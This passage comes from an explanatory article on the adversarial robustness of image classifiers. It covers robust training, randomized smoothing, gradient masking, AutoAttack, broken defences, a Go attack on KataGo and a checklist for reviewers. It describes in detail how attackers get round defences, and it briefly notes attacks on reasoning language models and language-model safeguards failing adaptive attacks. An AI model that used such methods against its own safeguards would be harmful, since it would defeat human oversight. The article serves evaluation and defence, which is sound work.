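However, the formula predicts that robust accuracy will level off at about 90 percent. Matching human performance, which Bartoldson and colleagues also put at about 90 percent, would take roughly 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest processors of 2024. The whole study used a little over 10²² operations, so the prediction extends the curve by a factor of about a hundred million. The exact figure means little, but the prediction is good evidence that larger training runs alone won't solve the problem soon.

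### Pictures that also fool people

Bartoldson and colleagues examined the 2,629 attacked test pictures that their best network got wrong. Three members of the team and GPT-4 classified each one. The people got about 64 percent right. Assuming they would also have recognised every attacked picture that the network got right, their average accuracy over the whole test set would be 90.46 percent.

The team judged 727 of the pictures invalid, meaning the labelled object was no longer recognisable. In 39 percent of these, most of the people saw the same wrong class as the network. The benchmark counts a network as wrong if it names what people see in an invalid picture. Without these pictures, the network's robust accuracy rises from 73.71 to 79.49 percent, and the estimate for people rises to 96.46 percent.

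The predicted limit for networks and the estimate for people are both about 90 percent, but the match may be partly a coincidence. The human figure comes from three researchers who knew the purpose of the test. The attack had targeted their network, not them, and attacking a different network would have produced different pictures. Bartoldson and colleagues cite earlier work by Gaziv and colleagues, who found that attacks on robust networks mislead people more often than attacks on ordinary ones. A change of 8/255 can also hide an object more easily in a picture only 32 pixels wide.

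### The best current figures

The most robust CIFAR-10 network on the RobustBench ranking classifies 75.28 percent of images correctly under AutoAttack. It is the network of Bartoldson and colleagues with an added step that requires no further training. Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues (2024), in *MeanSparse*, ran the training set through the finished network and recorded the mean and spread of every feature map. The added step replaces any value close to its map's mean with the mean itself. If a map has a mean of 2 and the threshold is 0.3, values of 1.8 and 2.2 both become 2, while a value of 3 stays 3. An attacker who shifts a feature slightly may therefore have no effect on the next layer.

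The addition raised robust accuracy by 1.6 points on CIFAR-10, 2.1 on CIFAR-100 and 2.6 on ImageNet, with almost no loss of accuracy on unaltered pictures. But the gradient is zero wherever the network replaces a value with the mean, which can hinder both real attackers and the attacks used to test the network.

*Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (Wang, 2026) reports a higher figure, 76.4 percent, with 91.9 percent on unaltered pictures. The method starts from the same network of Bartoldson and colleagues but chooses the class whose average features are nearest to the picture's. It calculates these averages partly from the other pictures being classified at the same time. Wang acknowledges that this design obscures the gradient, and therefore attacked two stand-in models and tested whether the altered pictures also fooled the new method. The original network scored 74.1 percent under Wang's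 tests, slightly more than under AutoAttack, so the tests may be a little too weak, and the 76.4 percent figure needs independent confirmation.

### The cost in ordinary accuracy

Papers on robust networks usually compare them with earlier robust networks, which hides how much accuracy these networks give up. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compares all 186 robust models on RobustBench with ordinary ones. The table shows the most robust model for each test and how far, on average, the robust models fall short of ordinary ones on unaltered pictures. Accuracies are in percent and shortfalls in percentage points.

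| Pictures and budget | Models | Best model, unaltered | Best model, attacked | Shortfall from best ordinary model | Shortfall from same or similar architecture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 98 | 93.6 | 75.28 | 12.0 | 7.6 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | 20 | 95.51 | 87.28 | 7.7 | 3.5 |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 38 | 75.13 | 44.78 | 29.5 | 17.5 |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | 30 | 78.80 | 62.12 | 17.9 | 8.5 |

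The best model in every row includes Amini and colleagues' addition. The newest model in the ranking dates from 2024, so developers may now be able to do better than the table shows.

The last column comes closest to measuring the effect of adversarial training itself, because it doesn't compare an old architecture with the best modern one. It is still approximate, since for about half of the models Bunzel found no published accuracy for the same architecture with ordinary training and used the figure for a related one. The original experiment by Mądry and colleagues gives a cleaner comparison. The same network scored 95.2 percent with ordinary training and 87.3 percent with adversarial training, which is 7.9 points lower.

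The accuracy gap between robust and ordinary models on unaltered pictures has narrowed over time. On ImageNet, robust models from 2019 averaged 62.56 percent, and those from 2024 averaged 77.35 percent. The best ordinary model improved less, from 87.54 to 91.00 percent.

By Goodfellow's rule, a defence that loses *a* points of accuracy on ordinary inputs and gains *b* points on attacked ones raises overall accuracy if attackers send more than *a*/(*a* + *b*) of the inputs. The best defended CIFAR-10 model loses 5.9 points compared with the best ordinary model. If the ordinary model got nothing right under attack, the defence would gain 75.28 points, and it would raise overall accuracy once attackers sent about 7 percent of the inputs. The same calculation gives thresholds of 16 percent for ImageNet and 32 percent for CIFAR-100. Few drivers meet altered road signs that often, though a single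 error at a junction may do far more harm than an average one.

### Whether the cost is necessary

In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2019), Tsipras and colleagues argued that for some data, any training method that makes a classifier robust also makes it less accurate on unaltered inputs. In a simplified version of their argument, a classifier has two sources of evidence about a road sign. The sign's shape indicates the right class 95 percent of the time, and the attacker can't change it. Thousands of faint pixel patterns each favour the right class by a small amount on average, but together they identify almost every sign. The attacker can shift each pattern by twice that amount, which makes the patterns on a stop sign look exactly like those on a speed limit sign.

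An input may have the shape of a stop sign but the patterns of a speed limit sign. If there is no attacker, it is one of the 5 percent of speed limit signs with a misleading shape, but if there is an attacker, it is usually a stop sign. The classifier receives the same numbers in both cases, so it has to give the same answer.

Those misleading signs make up 5 percent of the total, so a classifier that is 99 percent accurate without an attacker can get at most a fifth of them wrong. It can therefore answer "stop" for at most a fifth of such inputs. Under attack, 95 percent of stop signs look like this, so the classifier gets at most 19 percent of stop signs right. A classifier that uses only the shape is 95 percent accurate with or without an attacker. No classifier can have both 99 percent ordinary accuracy and high robust accuracy on this data, however large the network or training set.

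The proof applies to data built in this way, and nobody has shown that photographs or road signs have the same structure. People still recognize pictures accurately after small changes, which suggests that the shape-like evidence in real pictures is right much more than 95 percent of the time.

*Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition* (2022) replies that the fault lies in the usual definition of robustness, which requires the classifier to keep its answer for every change within the budget, even where the right answer has changed, as with the attacked horse that no longer looks like a horse. But removing such pictures raised the robust accuracy of Bartoldson and colleagues' network by only about six points, so the definition explains a small part of the network's errors.

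Other researchers treat the cost as something to adjust. Hongyang Zhang and colleagues divided the error under attack into two parts:

error under attack = ordinary error + share of pictures that are right but within reach of the boundary

The best CIFAR-10 model misclassifies 6.4 percent of unaltered pictures, and attacks cause errors on about another 18.3 percent, for a total error under attack of 24.7 percent. The TRADES training loss has one term for each kind of error and a number β that sets the balance between them. The first term is the ordinary loss on the unaltered picture, and the second measures how much an attack can change the network's output. A larger β increases robustness but lowers ordinary accuracy. Bartoldson and colleagues used a β of 5.

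Bunzel's comparison is more encouraging for small budgets than for large ones. The best model for the ℓ2 budget is 0.17 points more accurate on unaltered pictures than an ordinary network of a related design. MixedNUTS, which combines a robust classifier with an ordinary one, is 4.27 points less accurate than the best ordinary model on CIFAR-10, the smallest shortfall for the 8/255 budget. Some of the loss of accuracy therefore looks avoidable, but no robust model has yet matched the best ordinary one on any of the four tests.

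### Robust networks and human judgement

If adversarial training makes a network rely on evidence that people also use, robust networks should classify unfamiliar pictures much as people do. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, tested this with pictures designed to make two robust networks disagree. They searched the settings of a picture generator trained on ImageNet for pictures that one network confidently classified as, for example, a lion and the other as a race car. They produced 1,008 such pictures, covering the six possible pairs of four robust ImageNet classifiers. Sixty people then chose between the two classes, with ten judging each picture.

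The four networks matched a person's choice 48.6 to 51.3 percent of the time. The majority choice of the other people who saw the same picture matched that person's choice 85.0 to 86.8 percent of the time, so the pictures were not simply ambiguous. Even when all ten people agreed, each network matched them only about half the time.

The design partly explains the figure of 50 percent. The two networks in a pair always disagree, and people had to choose one of their two answers, so each choice matches exactly one network and the pair averages 50 percent. The main finding is that none of the four networks matched people's choices better than the others. A network that classified inputs as people do would have scored well above 50 percent. When Reznik and colleagues simulated people whose judgements followed one of the networks, that network matched the simulated choices 85.5 to 87.9 percent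 of the time.

Seventeen other robust models, which the search had not targeted, provide a fairer comparison. They agreed with individual people 67.3 percent of the time on average, while two people agreed with each other 81.3 percent of the time. Models with higher robust accuracy did not agree with people significantly more often.

Adversarial training may still bring networks closer to people than ordinary training does. In an earlier experiment by Golan and colleagues with digits and CIFAR-10 classes, people usually agreed with the robust network when it and an ordinary network classified a picture differently. The generated pictures also lie far outside the perturbation budget around any photograph, where adversarial training imposes no direct requirement. The networks' responses to them are therefore consistent with what adversarial training requires, which is much less than seeing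 as a person does.

### A guarantee from random noise

Adversarial training cannot guarantee robustness, even within the budget, because someone may find a better attack than the one used in training. *Randomised smoothing* provides a guarantee by changing how the classifier is used. The developer makes many copies of the picture, adds random noise to each, classifies them and returns the most common answer. The noise added to each value in the picture is drawn from a bell curve with standard deviation σ.

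Let p be the probability that the network gives the most common answer to a noisy copy. If p is above one half, no change to the picture with an ℓ2 length below

R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

can change the smoothed answer, as *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019) proves. Φ⁻¹(p) is the point on the standard bell curve with a share p of the probability below it. For σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, it is 1.28, and R is 0.64.

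The guarantee holds for any network because a small change to the picture barely changes the cloud of noisy copies around it. Most of the copies of the altered picture could also have been copies of the original. In the worst case, the network's boundary is a flat surface at right angles to the attacker's change, and a change of length r then lowers p to

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ)

With the numbers above, a change of length 0.3 lowers p from 0.90 to 0.75 at worst. A change of length 0.64 can lower it to 0.50, and with any longer change another class could win.

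A radius of 0.64 covers every attack within the ℓ2 budget of 0.5 that RobustBench uses. It doesn't cover the usual ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, which allows changes with an ℓ2 length of up to 1.74 on a CIFAR-10 picture, almost three times the radius. If every value changes by the same amount, the certificate covers a change of only about three grey levels per value.

Two adjustments could extend the radius to 1.74, and both are difficult. With σ still at 0.5, the network would have to give the same answer for more than 99.97 percent of the noisy copies. With σ at 1, about 96 percent would be enough, but the typical noise would be as large as the difference between black and white, and the network might not recognise the picture. Developers usually train the network on noisy pictures so that it classifies them more accurately, but too much noise destroys the information needed to classify them.

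Nobody can calculate p exactly for a deep network, so the developer estimates it from a sample. Suppose 900 of 1,000 noisy copies get the same answer. With 99.9 percent confidence, the developer can claim only that p is at least about 0.87, which reduces the radius from 0.64 to about 0.56. Even if all 1,000 copies agree, the developer can certify a radius of at most 1.23. Certifying a radius of 1.74 would take about 27,000 copies of one picture, all with the same answer. A car that has to classify many frames a second can't do this for each one.

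The guarantee also covers only whether the answer stays the same, not whether it is correct. A smoothed classifier that confidently mistakes a stop sign for a yield sign can have a large certified radius around its mistake. *Certified accuracy* is therefore the share of test pictures that the classifier gets right and whose certified radius is at least the budget. Apart from the small sampling risk, it cannot exceed the true robust accuracy. The robust accuracy measured with an attack such as AutoAttack can be too high, because a better attack might fool the classifier on more pictures.

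Most physical attacks fall far outside any such radius. Suppose a sticker covers a tenth of a 48-by-48-pixel image of a road sign and changes each covered color value by half its range. The change has an ℓ2 length of about 13, twenty times the radius in the example, but a person could still read the sign easily.

### Longer reasoning as a defence

Smoothing uses extra computing at inference to average out an attack, while a model that reasons in text before it answers can use extra computing to check its initial conclusion. Zaremba and colleagues at OpenAI tested this in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (2025) by letting the reasoning models o1-preview and o1-mini reason for longer, without any adversarial training for the tasks. The models became harder to fool across a variety of attacks, and in many cases the attacks' success rate fell towards zero. There were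 important exceptions, and the researchers also found new attacks aimed at the reasoning itself.

These were language models facing mostly text attacks, so the results are weak evidence about a road-sign classifier. A standard classifier can't think for longer, because it performs the same calculations on every picture. A vision-language model could notice that a speed limit makes no sense on a red octagon at a junction. But it reasons from the features its image network computes, and if an attack has changed those, the octagon may be missing from them. Longer reasoning also gives no certificate, so its benefit has to be estimated by attacking the model, which leaves it uncertain.

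## Checking a claim of robustness

Most claims of robustness are based on failed attacks rather than a certificate. When an attack finds no permitted change that fools the classifier, either no such change exists or the search missed it. Measured robust accuracy is therefore an upper bound on the true figure, and further attacks can lower it but not raise it.

Suppose one attack fools a classifier on 300 of 1,000 pictures and another fools it on 250, including 100 that withstood the first. Separately, the attacks give robust accuracies of 70 and 75 percent, but only 60 percent of the pictures withstood both. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) recommends counting picture by picture, so that a picture counts as robust only if it withstands every attack. It also calls for *adaptive attacks*, which are designed after the defence is complete,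 with full knowledge of how it works, and are restricted only by the threat model.

### Gradient masking on a staircase

*Gradient masking* means that a defence deprives the attacker of useful gradients without removing the adversarial examples. A classifier with a single input x between 0 and 1 can illustrate this. It computes the score 5 − 10x and answers "stop" if the score is above zero. A sign with x = 0.42 scores 0.8. The gradient is −10, so an attacker who can change x by at most 0.1 knows that raising x lowers the score. The attacker moves x to 0.52, which gives a score of −0.2.

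Now the developer adds a defence that rounds x down to one decimal place. The score then changes in steps, and it stays at 1 from 0.4 up to 0.5. The gradient at 0.42 is zero, so projected gradient descent never moves x, and the developer records a failed attack. But the boundary is still at 0.5. At 0.52 the rounded input is 0.5, the score is 0, and the classifier no longer outputs "stop".

The attacker can find the error without the gradient. A change computed on the version without rounding also works on the version with it. About one in ten random changes within the budget succeeds too. The attacker can also compare the scores at 0.32 and 0.52, which are 2 and 0, to get an average slope of −10, the same as before the defence.

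Thermometer encoding, a real defence, worked much like this staircase. It replaces each colour value with a row of ones and zeros. On a ten-level scale, both 0.66 and 0.69 become 1111110000. Combined with adversarial training, it seemed to give 80 percent robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a budget of about 8/255. Athalye and colleagues kept the steps when computing the network's answer but replaced them with ramps when computing the gradient. Accuracy fell to 30 percent, below the 47 percent they measured for adversarial training alone, because the defended network had trained against a weak attack and had not learned to resist a stronger one.

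Randomness can mask gradients too, because the gradient for one random draw may be wrong for the next. The attacker then averages the gradient over many draws. Very long computations can make the gradient too small or too large to use, and the attacker has to find a shorter calculation that bypasses them.

### Five symptoms

Athalye and colleagues list five results that suggest gradient masking.

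| Symptom | Why it is suspicious |
|---|---|
| A one-step attack fools more pictures than a many-step attack | The many-step attack should be stronger, so it has probably got stuck |
| A black-box attack does better than a white-box attack | An attacker with the weights can do everything that one without them can |
| Random changes succeed where the gradient attack fails | A working search should beat guessing |
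| A larger budget hardly helps the attacker | It permits many more changes, including all the earlier ones |
| Some pictures survive an unlimited budget | The attacker could replace the picture with one from another class |

The last check also works with a limited budget. If each pixel value may change by half of its range, the attacker can turn every picture into the same uniform grey. The classifier must then give every picture the same answer, so its robust accuracy can't exceed the share of pictures in the most common class. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) notes that one defence for handwritten digits kept some accuracy at this budget in its developers' own tests, which must therefore have missed adversarial examples.

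A defence can fail without showing any of these symptoms. One detector adds noise to each input and rejects it if the network's scores shift too much. Its developers reported that it caught 71.4 percent of attacks, and Tramèr and colleagues saw no clear warning signs in the evaluation. Tramèr's team then altered pictures so that the network's scores matched those of an ordinary picture from another class, even after noise was added. Every altered picture fooled the classifier, and the detector caught none. The detector had caught standard attacks because they tend to produce unusually high confidence or stop very close to the boundary.

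### Defences that failed a second test

Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from the ICLR 2018 conference whose developers claimed white-box robustness without a certificate. They attacked each one under its own threat model. Seven relied on masked gradients, and the new attacks defeated six of these completely and one partly. The two that held up used forms of adversarial training.

By 2020 nearly all developers were testing their defences with attacks they considered adaptive. Tramèr and colleagues picked thirteen defences from leading conferences to illustrate different ideas, read the papers and code, and worked out why each evaluation might have missed something. They circumvented all thirteen, mostly with simpler attacks than the developers had used. They reported every defence they selected, but they didn't select them at random, so the result can't be used to estimate how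 often defences fail in general.

The table compares the robust accuracy (in percent) that developers reported for each defence with its accuracy under an attack tailored to it. The last row comes from Tramèr and colleagues, and the others come from Athalye and colleagues.

| Defence | Pictures | Reported | Fitted attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | 80 | 30 |
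| PixelDefend, which moves each picture towards what a generative model finds likely | CIFAR-10 | 46 | 9 |
| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet | 32.8 | 0 |
| k-Winners-Take-All with adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | 50.0 | 0.16 |

The paper that proposed random resizing dismissed an attack covering more of the possible random choices as computationally impossible, but averaging the gradient over random draws was enough to defeat the defense.

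k-Winners-Take-All masks gradients on purpose. Each layer keeps only its largest values, in this case the top tenth, and sets the rest to zero. A tiny change to the picture alters which values survive, so the loss jumps about and the gradient at any one point is misleading. Tramèr and colleagues averaged it over 20,000 randomly shifted copies of the picture at each step, which recovered the overall slope, much as the comparison between 0.32 and 0.52 did on the staircase.

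These failures have continued. Sabre, a defence published at a leading security conference in 2024, had a bug in its evaluation code. In *Cutting through Buggy Adversarial Example Defenses*, Carlini (2024) noticed signs of gradient masking in the reported results and reduced Sabre's robust accuracy to zero by correcting one line. Its developers then changed the defence, and Carlini broke the new version by modifying one more line.

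*Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) describes a persistent cycle of this kind, going back to 2017, when Carlini and Wagner evaded ten detection methods. Adversarial training has held up much better.

### The four attacks in AutoAttack

Developers often test their own defences with badly tuned attacks. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, therefore built AutoAttack, which has no settings to tune. It combines four attacks:

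1. Projected gradient descent on the usual cross-entropy loss, with a step size that adjusts itself. The first step is twice the budget. At fixed checkpoints the attack halves the step if progress has slowed, and continues from the best picture so far.
2. The same search with a different loss, aimed in turn at the nine wrong classes with the highest scores.
3. FAB, a minimum-change attack, aimed at the same nine classes.
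4. Square Attack, which changes randomly chosen squares of the picture and keeps the changes that help. It uses up to 5,000 queries and no gradients.

Carlini and Wagner had found that cross-entropy gives almost no gradient when a network is very sure of its answer, and the second attack avoids this. Its basic loss is

−(correct score − highest other score) / (highest score − third-highest score)

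If the scores are 5, 3 and 1 and the first class is correct, this loss is −2/4, or −0.5. Multiplying every score by 100 changes neither the classifier's answers nor this loss, but it makes the cross-entropy gradient exactly zero in computer arithmetic.

A picture counts as correct only if the network still classifies it correctly under all four attacks. The table shows why it matters to use different kinds of attack. It gives the accuracies, in percent, of three CIFAR-10 networks at a budget of about 8/255.

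| Network | Unaltered | Cross-entropy | Second loss | FAB | Square | All four | Reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training (Mądry and colleagues) | 87.14 | 44.75 | 44.28 | 44.75 | 53.10 | 44.04 | 47.04 |
| Defence by Atzmon and colleagues | 81.30 | 79.67 | 41.16 | 40.73 | 47.99 | 40.22 | 43.17 |
| k-Winners-Take-All | 79.28 | 39.99 | 32.34 | 79.28 | 20.44 | 18.50 | 52.4 |

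The cross-entropy attack almost completely failed on the second network, but the developers had evidently used a better attack, because their own figure was only three points too high. For 48 of the 49 networks without randomness, AutoAttack gave a lower figure than the developers had. The difference was more than 10 points for 13 networks and more than 30 for eight.

AutoAttack can still overestimate robustness. It left k-Winners-Take-All with 18.50 percent accuracy, while the attack that Tramèr and colleagues fitted to this defense left 0.16 percent at practically the same budget, though possibly on a different copy of the network. One warning sign in the AutoAttack results was that Square Attack, which uses no gradients, beat the three attacks that do. A small lead is less alarming. Square Attack also did best against the robust digit network of Mądry and colleagues, by two points, and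 that network still kept 88.5 percent accuracy.

Defences that make random choices need a modified version of AutoAttack. For these, Croce and Hein averaged 20 gradients at each step and left out FAB, because the inputs it finds lie so close to the boundary that a little randomness makes them fail. AutoAttack searches only for inputs that get the wrong class, so it isn't designed to evade detectors. The top network on RobustBench also needs an attack adapted to it, since its added step flattens gradients, as rounding does on the staircase. Croce and Hein recommend AutoAttack as a minimum test, and Tramèr and colleagues argue that adaptive attacks can't be automated.

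### Watching an attack step by step

A reviewer might try to judge a defence by how an attack progresses as well as by how often it succeeds. In *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, Durgule (2026) recorded 20-step attacks on 3,000 pictures of clothing for each of three small networks. One had ordinary training, and the others had adversarial training with budgets of 0.1 and 0.2. The table shows the networks' accuracy in percent.

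| Training | Unaltered | Attack budget 0.1 | Attack budget 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.61 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Adversarial, 0.1 | 86.02 | 72.98 | 8.35 |
| Adversarial, 0.2 | 84.43 | 75.26 | 68.24 |

The average loss of the two robust networks rose along nearly the same curve, to 0.388 and 0.440. Durgule concludes that loss curves are a poor guide to robustness, since one network classifies 8.35 percent of attacked inputs correctly and the other 68.24 percent. But those accuracies were measured with an attack budget of 0.2, while the curves were measured with a budget of 0.1. At 0.1 the two networks are almost equally robust, so we would expect similar curves.

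Durgule prefers to count the steps until the first wrong answer because he finds that this separates the networks more clearly. At this budget, the count can't separate the two robust networks by much, because in the stronger test with restarts they still correctly classify about 85 and 89 percent of the pictures they normally get right.

The result on gradient directions is more useful. Durgule measured how similar the gradient's direction was from one step to the next, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated. At the first step, the average was 0.758 for the network trained at 0.1 and 0.198 for the one trained at 0.2. The second network is far more robust to large changes, so unstable gradients can occur in a robust network and don't prove masking. The evidence comes from one small architecture and one set of pictures, and doesn't include tests with AutoAttack.

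### A classifier trained by reinforcement learning

Zou, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based Adversarial Optimization*, trained classifiers by trial and error. The network picked a class, half the time at random, and received a reward only if it was right. On CIFAR-10, accuracy under a projected gradient descent attack was 56 percent, compared with 5 percent after ordinary training. Accuracy on unaltered pictures was only two or three points lower.

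Zou and colleagues also ran AutoAttack and tested their networks on pictures altered to fool the ordinary network. The table shows the percentage accuracy of their six-layer networks. The AutoAttack column gives the last figure they report, which seems to count only pictures that were still classified correctly after every attack in AutoAttack.

| Training | Projected gradient descent | Transfer from ordinary network | AutoAttack |
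|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 5.00 | not applicable | 11.6 |
| Ordinary, with adversarial training | 4.96 | 9.53 | 19.55 |
| Reinforcement learning | 55.77 | 8.29 | 11.96 |
| Reinforcement learning, with adversarial training | 48.63 | 30.88 | 32.41 |

The network in the third row has two of the five symptoms. Transferred pictures fooled it far more often than the white-box attack did. Raising the ℓ2 budget from 0.5 to 2 also lowered its accuracy only from 71.17 to 69.05 percent. Zou and colleagues conclude, correctly for this network, that reinforcement learning makes adversarial examples harder to find with gradients but doesn't remove them. This is gradient masking, although they present it as a useful layer of defence.

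Their claim for the last row is stronger and harder to assess. Under AutoAttack, that network is about 13 points more accurate than one given ordinary adversarial training. But on pictures altered to fool the network in the second row, the last-row network's accuracy fell to 22.56 percent, less than half the figure for the direct attack, so its gradients seem to be masked too. On CIFAR-100 the lead under AutoAttack shrinks to about one point, and on a 100-class version of ImageNet to less than one.

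The direct attack may not have worked properly. Its ℓ2 budget was 7, fourteen times the usual 0.5, yet an undefended ResNet-18 got 46.08 percent right. Zou and colleagues attribute this to the smoothness of deeper architectures. A weak attack is a likelier explanation, because Paiton and colleagues fooled an ordinary network on all 100 of their pictures with changes of length 0.5. The ordinary six-layer network also did better under AutoAttack than under the simpler attack, although the stated budget was the same.

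Nobody has yet designed an attack specifically for these networks, and Zou and colleagues leave that to future work. Such an attack could average the gradient over slightly altered copies of the image, as was done against k-Winners-Take-All, or start its search from an image crafted to fool another network that already comes close to fooling this one.

### A losing pattern in Go

Defences also fail against new attacks in settings without images or a limit on how much an attacker can change the input. The program KataGo plays the board game Go better than any human, but researchers found that it loses to a strange strategy. The opponent lets KataGo form a ring of stones, surrounds the ring, and captures it before KataGo responds to the danger.

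Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?*, tested three defences. One trained KataGo on hand-made positions containing the pattern, another alternated between training new attackers and retraining the program against them, and the third replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a vision transformer. Some stopped the original attack, but none withstood attackers newly trained against the defended program. Most of the successful new strategies were variations on the same ring.

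Some of these defences would have looked successful if they had been tested only against the original attack. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues found in *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) that safeguards for language models also failed against attacks adapted to them.

### A checklist for a reviewer

In this invented example, a supplier advertises a road-sign classifier as "robust to adversarial attacks". The classifier rounds each colour value down to one of eight values, 32 grey levels apart, before the network receives the picture. The supplier reports 98 percent accuracy on unaltered German test signs and 91 percent on signs attacked with 20 steps of projected gradient descent. All the results below are also invented. The checks that take the least work come first, so a reviewer can often stop early.

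1. Turn the claim into one that a test could refute. The supplier agrees to "at least 91 percent on the 12,630 German test pictures, with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, against an attacker who knows the weights and the rounding".
2. Get the code and weights, and reproduce the reported figures. The reviewer gets 98 and 91 percent, and checks that the attack runs on the same version of the classifier as the accuracy test.
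3. Raise the budget to 128/255, which allows the attacker to turn every sign grey. Accuracy is still 74 percent, so the attack isn't working.
4. Try attacks that don't need the defended classifier's gradient. Pictures altered to fool the same network without rounding reduce accuracy to 22 percent, and Square Attack reduces it to 35. Both beat the white-box attack, which points to gradient masking.
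5. Run AutoAttack, and count a picture as correct only if it has survived every attack so far. This leaves 17 percent.
6. Fit an attack to the defence. The reviewer keeps the rounding when computing the answer, leaves it out when computing the gradient, starts from several random points and continues until more steps no longer help. Accuracy drops to 4 percent. A change of 8 grey levels pushes about a quarter of the values over a step, and each of those then moves by 32 levels, so the average effect is the same as without rounding. If accuracy had stayed near 91 percent, the reviewer could have reported only that the listed attacks failed.
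7. Attack the same network without the defence. It gets 3 percent right, so against these attacks the rounding adds only about one point.
8. Compare the budget with what an attacker could do on a road. A sticker changes a few pixels by far more than 8/255, so a classifier that passed every earlier check would still need tests with printed signs, and with the complete car.
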